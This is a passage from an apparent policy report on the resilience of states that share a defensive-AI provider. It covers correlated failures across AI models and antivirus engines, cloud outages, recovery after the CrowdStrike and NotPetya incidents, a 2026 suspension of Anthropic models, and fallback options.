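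The agents' programs seem to have shared a larger part of their failures than the students' did, even though the excess is less than fourfold instead of tenfold. The excess is a poor guide here because a test that two programs fail counts the same as one that twenty fail. Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. This reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups made no mistakes. A vote among three can go wrong only if at least two of them fail, so the average pair must have failed together at least 44 times (131/3). That is at least 11% of an average program's failures, compared with 2% for the students. Even programs from different agents or in different languages often failed on the same tests. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a vague joint list of what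 counts as an attack could cause problems for an alliance with any number of providers.

Other experiments had similar results. Almeida and colleagues had 14 models write programs for three small mathematical problems and found that pairs of programs, especially mixed pairs, were more reliable than single programs. The gain varied with the problem and the programming language, and correlated failures remained. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 224 problems and twelve models. Programs from the same model were very similar, and mixing models helped only partly.

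### Antivirus engines on the same malware

Antivirus engines are closer than a launch program to a product that detects attacks. For *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) collected 1,599 malware samples from honeypots over 178 days in 2008. They submitted each sample to up to 32 antivirus engines every day for at least a month, using a website that keeps the engines up to date.

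No engine caught everything. All but one of the 1,599 samples got past at least one of the 32 engines at some point, but none got past more than 21. The researchers then calculated how pairs of engines would perform if a user trusted an alarm from either one. Of the 496 possible pairs, 91 (18%) missed nothing, and 163 (33%) did better than the best single engine. But pairing two weak engines helped little, and 14 of the 15 pairs made from the six worst engines stayed in the lowest group.

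Updates also made some engines worse. One engine stopped detecting 586 samples it had caught earlier, probably because its maker had changed or deleted some rules. A second engine would often have caught the samples the first one lost, since engines tended to lose different samples on different days. This is the best evidence that a second provider can protect a state against a silent fault in the first one's updates.

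A second provider may not help quite as much today. Gashi and colleagues tested only the part of each product that compares files with known malware, and they used malware that was already spreading. The test contained no harmless files, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a pair of engines that raises an alarm whenever either one does will produce the false alarms of both. The engines were also not entirely separate, because the website sent all the vendors the samples that few engines had caught, and they learned from these. Sharing samples helps detection, but a mistake in the shared material could mislead all the engines.

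### AI models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. In a dataset of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second dataset of 349 models answering 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

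After allowing for other factors, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often in the first dataset and seven in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a state that wants two excellent providers, because the best models may also be the most likely to be wrong in the same way.

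These percentages describe only cases where both models are wrong, whereas a defender mainly needs to know how often that happens, so they are not estimates of *β*. On the yes-or-no question of whether an attack is under way, two models that are both wrong always agree. The test questions also covered general knowledge, not cyber defence.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation, between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when estimating the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Some of this correlation reflects how surprising the events were, not anything the models have in common. The paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three forecasters who answered 50% to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors,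 because only the outcomes would vary.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes a general version of this objection. Whether two models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect, and models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree often even if nothing else connects them. This matters when the aim is to blame the models' makers for being too alike. A state under attack loses both its defences whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If two providers fail together because they trained on the same data, a third with different data may help, but if the attack is hard to detect, the third may miss it too.

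States that run their own copies of one model gain much less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model. A group of *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4. Ten states running the same weights on their own computers would be safe from an outage at the provider's data centre, but they would have little more than one independent judgement of whether something is an attack.

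The most useful evidence would come from testing the two providers' services on the same attacks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar audit, which compares how the models behave and checks the result against the kind of failure that matters. The test would need many attacks. If each service misses 1% of attacks and a fifth of those misses are shared, both would miss only about two attacks in 1,000. Finding twenty shared misses would take around 10,000 attacks.

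Providers could also try to make their models fail differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explores how to train accurate models that make errors on different cases. It draws on earlier findings that, for many tasks, several equally accurate models give different answers on individual cases, so making models more diverse need not make them less accurate. But two competing providers have little reason to coordinate their training this way unless a large customer asks them to.

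These results leave a wide range for *β*. It was about 2% for the students' programs, at least 11% for the AI agents' programs, and 11% to 20% for oil and gas equipment. The example's 20% is therefore somewhat cautious for the software alone, but providers also depend on things they did not write.

### What both providers rent

An AI provider needs data centres, network connections, login systems and a way to direct users to its servers, and it usually buys some of these from other companies. In November 2025 one bad file at Cloudflare disrupted both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the beta-factor model, a shared supplier adds to *β*. If 0.3 percentage points of each provider's 1% risk come from the same cloud host, *β* is at least 30%, however different the two providers' AI models are.

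An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to a large part of the internet, showed how far such a failure can reach on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it began in the system that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, in its Northern Virginia region. One program regularly drew up a new plan with the right addresses, and a second program applied the plans. Amazon ran three copies of the second program, in separate groups of data centres, so that the system would keep working if any one copy failed.

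That night one copy was unusually slow, and it was still applying an old plan when another copy finished applying a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was new enough, but that check was now out of date, and it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database. None of the copies could repair the damage, so engineers had to. Each copy had worked as designed. The failure came from two of them working at the same time, which was possible only because Amazon ran backup copies to protect against a broken machine.

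The database was working again in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers depended on the database, so customers couldn't start new virtual machines. When the database came back, that system had such a large backlog that it made no progress until engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of it. Automatic health checks then made the disruption worse by taking working servers out of service when the network was slow to recognise new ones.

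Virtual machines that were already running kept working normally. A defensive AI hosted there might have seemed fine until it needed more computers, which it would need most during a large attack.

Paying for data centres in other regions did not fully protect customers. Some couldn't log in to manage their systems because the login went through Northern Virginia. A defect made Redshift, an Amazon data service, look up a common type of account in Virginia, so users with those accounts could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half. Amazon's customer support system switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because it received invalid account data, and Amazon had only prepared it for getting no response. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach them, though the copies were out of sync with Virginia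 for a while.

The outage also affected people who had never chosen Amazon. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. An official who turned to Signal because a government system on AWS had failed would have found the backup down for the same reason.

A state can ask both of its providers where their models run, who handles their logins and which companies stand between them and their users. The answers may still miss an unplanned dependency like Redshift's, which came from a defect. The surest way to find such links is to deliberately cut off a region or supplier on a quiet day and see what else stops working.

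## How long states could manage without the service

If a state cuts off its supplier on a quiet day as a test, it can see what stops immediately, but not what would happen in the third week. A short outage may be only a nuisance, even if it affects every state in a scheme. An outage could become a catastrophe if it lasts a long time, if somebody attacks while the defence is down, if hospitals and power companies also stop working, or if every state needs the same few experts to recover.

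How long a state could manage also depends on how the service fails. A faulty update that crashes the machines it was meant to protect does harm immediately. If a hosted service disappears, the machines keep running, and any harm comes later, from intruders or flaws that go undetected.

### What a gap adds to the risk

In the earlier worked example, a state's own risk of a severe failure was 10% a year without the shared service and 4% with it. If the service disappears for 19 days and attacks are spread evenly over the year, the gap adds 6% × 19/365, or about 0.3 percentage points, to that year's risk. A three-month gap adds about 1.5 points, and most states could tolerate either increase.

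Attackers may not spread their attacks evenly, however, because outages at large providers are widely known. On the day of the CrowdStrike crash, the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, warned customers that "adversaries and bad actors will try to exploit events like this". An attacker who caused the outage, or who already had an unused way into several states' systems, could do most of the damage on the first night. A quick repair helps less against such an attacker than another defence that works in the first few hours.

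### Repairing machines and rebuilding networks

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines had to be repaired one by one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online on 24 July, five days after the crash, and about 99% on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% means practically full recovery. Both percentages include machines that never crashed. If half of all the machines had crashed, 97% overall would mean that 94% of the crashed ones were back.

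Customers and CrowdStrike's staff did the first repairs by hand, and the company introduced automated methods on 22 July. If repairing each of the 8.5 million machines took half an hour, as one security executive estimated for McAfee's crash in 2010, the work would have taken about 106,000 technicians five eight-hour days. Repairs on this scale were possible because each one was simple and many organisations could use their own staff.

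Maersk's recovery from NotPetya needed much rarer skills, because the attack had destroyed data. The shipping company's Windows network depended on about 150 domain controllers, servers that record who may use which systems. The controllers constantly copied their data to each other so that any one could replace the rest. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once, according to *WIRED*'s account of the attack, quoted in Bekker (2018). One survived, in an office in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya struck.

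The office's internet connection would have taken days to send the several hundred gigabytes to Britain, where Maersk was organising the recovery, and none of the Ghanaian staff had a British visa. So one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London, according to a passage of the same account in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* and Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*, which both draw on Maersk security chiefs, place the surviving copy in Lagos, Nigeria. In all the accounts, a power cut saved the copy.

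Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he would normally expect to take six months. CIO Dive reports that Maersk's volume of business fell by only 20% in that time, although the company was working almost without computers. The consultancy Deloitte says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that more than 130 of its people helped Maersk rebuild all its technology in five weeks. Snabe's ten days probably covered only the core systems.

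Those 130 specialists were working for one company. Suppose twenty states each need a team like that for five weeks, and only three such teams exist. The last two states would recover after 35 weeks. The average recovery would take just over 19 weeks, nearly four times as long as for a state that failed alone. The teams would probably restore hospitals and power companies in every state before any tax offices, which would reduce the harm but not the total work. The provider's engineers might be the scarcest experts, since they would also have to repair the update channel.

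A hospital can postpone most scans for a day but not for three weeks, and how long an outage lasts depends largely on whether the data survive. Tully and colleagues found that most of the connections to patient records that failed on the day of the CrowdStrike crash were working again soon afterwards. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital to work without its systems, the interruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million.

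### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 several governments suddenly lost a defensive AI, or the prospect of one, because of a US export-control order rather than an update. Anthropic received the order from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two products share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected defenders.

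Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that its other models were not affected. The company disagreed with the order and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's filters.

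This was neither a faulty nor a compromised update. Anthropic switched off a working service because the government ordered it to.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, but foreign governments still had no date for access, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July with changed filters. At that point Anthropic was still discussing Mythos 5 for its international partners with the government. The approved American organisations had waited 14 days for Mythos 5 and the public 19 days for Fable 5, but foreign defenders had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

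### Which governments lost access

The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also affected the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people who said that parts of the agency had lost Mythos 5. It also cites an unnamed official who said that the NSA's red teams, which test its own networks by attacking them, lost Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing. CISA, which helps defend civilian agencies, may have had no access to lose, since it did not have Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

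British security agencies had been using Mythos Preview through the country's AI Security Institute. The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* adds that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. The article doesn't name any of them. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily.

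Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Japan's government and several of its banks received access to Mythos on 2 June. Two weeks later they were still setting up a place to test it. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters on 16 June that the suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" at that stage. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she was more concerned that releasing the two models worldwide, even for three days, might have increased the risk of attacks.

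The European Union had not yet started using Mythos when the order came. Anthropic offered it access in early June, and the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, by which time Anthropic had a newer version that ENISA did not get. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also mentions months of bargaining over the terms, so the order explains only part of the delay.

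### What they used instead

Glasswing partners should have been able to keep using Mythos Preview, because the order named only the two newer models. Reports conflict on whether the NSA kept access. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still have earlier versions under previous arrangements, while the official's account of the red teams suggests that some users lost access to all the models. It is unclear how many other partners kept using the older model.

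Customers of the disabled models could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, but not always quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises them to find every internal tool that calls a suspended model, including tools that call it under another name. It also advises them to check their data rules, their promises to customers and whether the substitute needs testing before they redirect the work. A government would have at least as much to check, and would do better to finish checking before it needs the substitute.

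Japan was already testing a model from a second company, and Katayama wanted to speed up those tests. Katayama called the company only "Company B", but it was presumably OpenAI, whose chief technology officer was in Japan that day. The EU also had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI by July.

However, access to the second company's newest model also depended on the US government. On 26 June, while foreign governments were still waiting for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the US government had approved, according to Semafor. Chatham House reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request. A foreign state with contracts at both companies could still use their older models that day, but had no assured access to the newest model from either.

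### Whether anyone came to harm

The published accounts describe lost time and frustration, but no successful attack traced to the suspension. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that many companies were using Mythos to find flaws and test new defences, and that the order cut this short. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. The legal start-up Legion sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, SC Media UK reports.

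This is only weak evidence that the gap was harmless. Nobody would notice that a flaw had stayed hidden for 19 extra days unless an attacker used it, and perhaps not even then. Mozilla found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Pausing a search like that could leave many flaws open a little longer.

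But defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. In August an American official, Michael Duffy, described a record backlog of unrepaired flaws in E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. A team with hundreds of known flaws to fix can do useful work for three weeks without finding more. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) goes further, relaying security experts' advice to operators of industrial systems that "You don't need Mythos."

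Both points would be weaker for an AI that watches live networks and stops intruders, because defenders can catch up on a delayed search for flaws but can't stop an attack that succeeded while the service was down.

### What an order has in common with an outage

A technical failure could cut off a hosted service as suddenly as a legal order, and customers would have much the same immediate options. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable together because they used the same model and were covered by the same legal order, so a state that had bought one as a backup for the other would have lost both.

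The suspension also gave allies little reason to expect priority, because American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A provider recovering from a real failure would also have to decide whom to reconnect first, and states could settle that order in the contract. A white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), recommends seeking guarantees of access from other governments rather than from companies. It also warns that a provider could run out of money and withdraw its service.

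Some observers think the order was not meant to cut off allies. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials were trying to deal with a safety problem and that export control was probably the only legal tool they had. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Scientific American that the government really wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. If either is right, the allies lost access without being the target, as they would in an accidental failure.

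June is a poor comparison for a compromised update. In June everyone knew within hours that the models were gone, and nobody had reason to distrust Anthropic's other models. If an attacker had broken into Anthropic's systems, its customers might not have found out for months, and they could not have assumed that Opus 4.8 was safe.

### Four kinds of fallback

Some governments already ask essential services to prepare for long periods without outside connections. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital control systems from all other networks for three months while still providing critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. CISA's guidance of the same name advises operators to assume that suppliers and internet connections will be unreliable in a conflict. Cybersecurity Dive reports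 that operators should plan to work in isolation "for weeks to months". These are goals, and many operators may be far from reaching them.

States that share a provider have four main kinds of fallback:

| Fallback | Main cost | How it ages | In an outage | After a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last trusted version, held locally | Computers and people to run it | It lacks everything learned since the copy | Works | Works if the copy is older than the attack |
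| Older model from the same provider | Little | Attackers' tools overtake it | Works only if the provider's systems do | Unsafe until investigators clear it |
| Second supplier on standby | Another contract, reserved capacity and tests | Slowly, if the supplier updates it | Works unless both share the cause | Works unless the attacker reached both |
| Trained staff and drills | Salaries and practice time | Skills fade without use | Works, but slowly | Works, but slowly |

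A local copy has to be old enough to predate any compromise. SolarWinds' backdoor went undetected for about eight months, so a customer who had kept only the previous month's version would usually have restored the backdoor too. A state should keep several dated versions going back at least a year. Some of them should be disconnected from every network, because NotPetya destroyed the backups it could reach, and Maersk's last domain controller survived only because it was offline.

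Returning to an old version can also conflict with The Update Framework, a useful safeguard that makes machines refuse old files. A state that wants to go back needs a procedure for authorising one particular old version, and it should test that procedure before an emergency.

An *older hosted model* is the cheapest fallback, and was the most obvious one in June 2026, but it may be much weaker. Mozilla found 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and later found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview. The difference is large, though this isn't a fair comparison of the two models, since Mozilla searched different versions of Firefox and may have put more effort into one search than the other.

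Attackers' tools also improve. The University of Surrey cites results that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 for AI models attempting a simulated attack on a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the steps, at about £65 per attempt. A defence that received no updates during that period would have faced much stronger attackers by the end.

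Ordinary precautions go out of date more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted attacks documented so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They argue that a country with limited money gets more protection from fixing these weaknesses than from training its own advanced model. Fixing them would also make the loss of a shared service less urgent, because fewer attacks would get through without it.

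If twenty states switch to a second supplier on the same morning, it may not have enough computers for all of them. A standby contract should therefore reserve capacity, although paying for computers that mostly sit idle could be expensive.

An open-weight model on a state's own machines avoids that queue, but its use has political limits. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United States has considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If Washington asked its allies to do the same, their main service and their fallback would both depend on one government's decisions. That government could press them to stop using a model they had already downloaded, but it couldn't switch the model off.

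A state's fallback depends on how it receives its defensive AI. If it receives only shared outputs, the patches it has installed keep working, but it must search for new flaws more slowly. A state that runs the model itself can return to an earlier version if it can tell which one is clean. A state that uses a hosted service has no copy to return to, so it needs another supplier or a separate model on its own machines.

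States that have given up frontier AI in exchange for a hosted service could also ask for the weights of an older model to keep as a reserve. The provider would risk less by handing over last year's model than this year's, because attackers may already have something similar. For the same reason, last year's model would be a weaker defence.

### Whether people keep the skills they stop using

Staff who can work without AI are useful after any of these failures, even when nobody yet knows which software to trust. Maersk's volume fell by only 20% during ten days of manual work, which suggests that people can do a lot by hand for a short time. But moving containers with improvised paperwork is easier than finding an intruder among millions of log entries.

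Some evidence suggests that people lose unaided skill when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors were also examining images, so the result may not apply to analysts defending a network.

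Older research on pilots suggests that manual skills fade more slowly than the ability to work out what is happening. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If security analysts are similar, a drill in which they follow a checklist for restoring backups would leave out the harder part, working out what has happened.

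A state could have its analysts spend one day a month investigating a realistic attack without the AI. For a team of 40, this would take 480 working days a year, or about two full-time jobs, and less if they also did ordinary work on those days. The AI could keep running, with a separate group watching its alarms, so that the network stayed protected. Comparing the attacks that the analysts and the AI each missed would give the state its own estimate of what it would lose in an outage, and repeating the exercise would show whether its analysts were getting worse.
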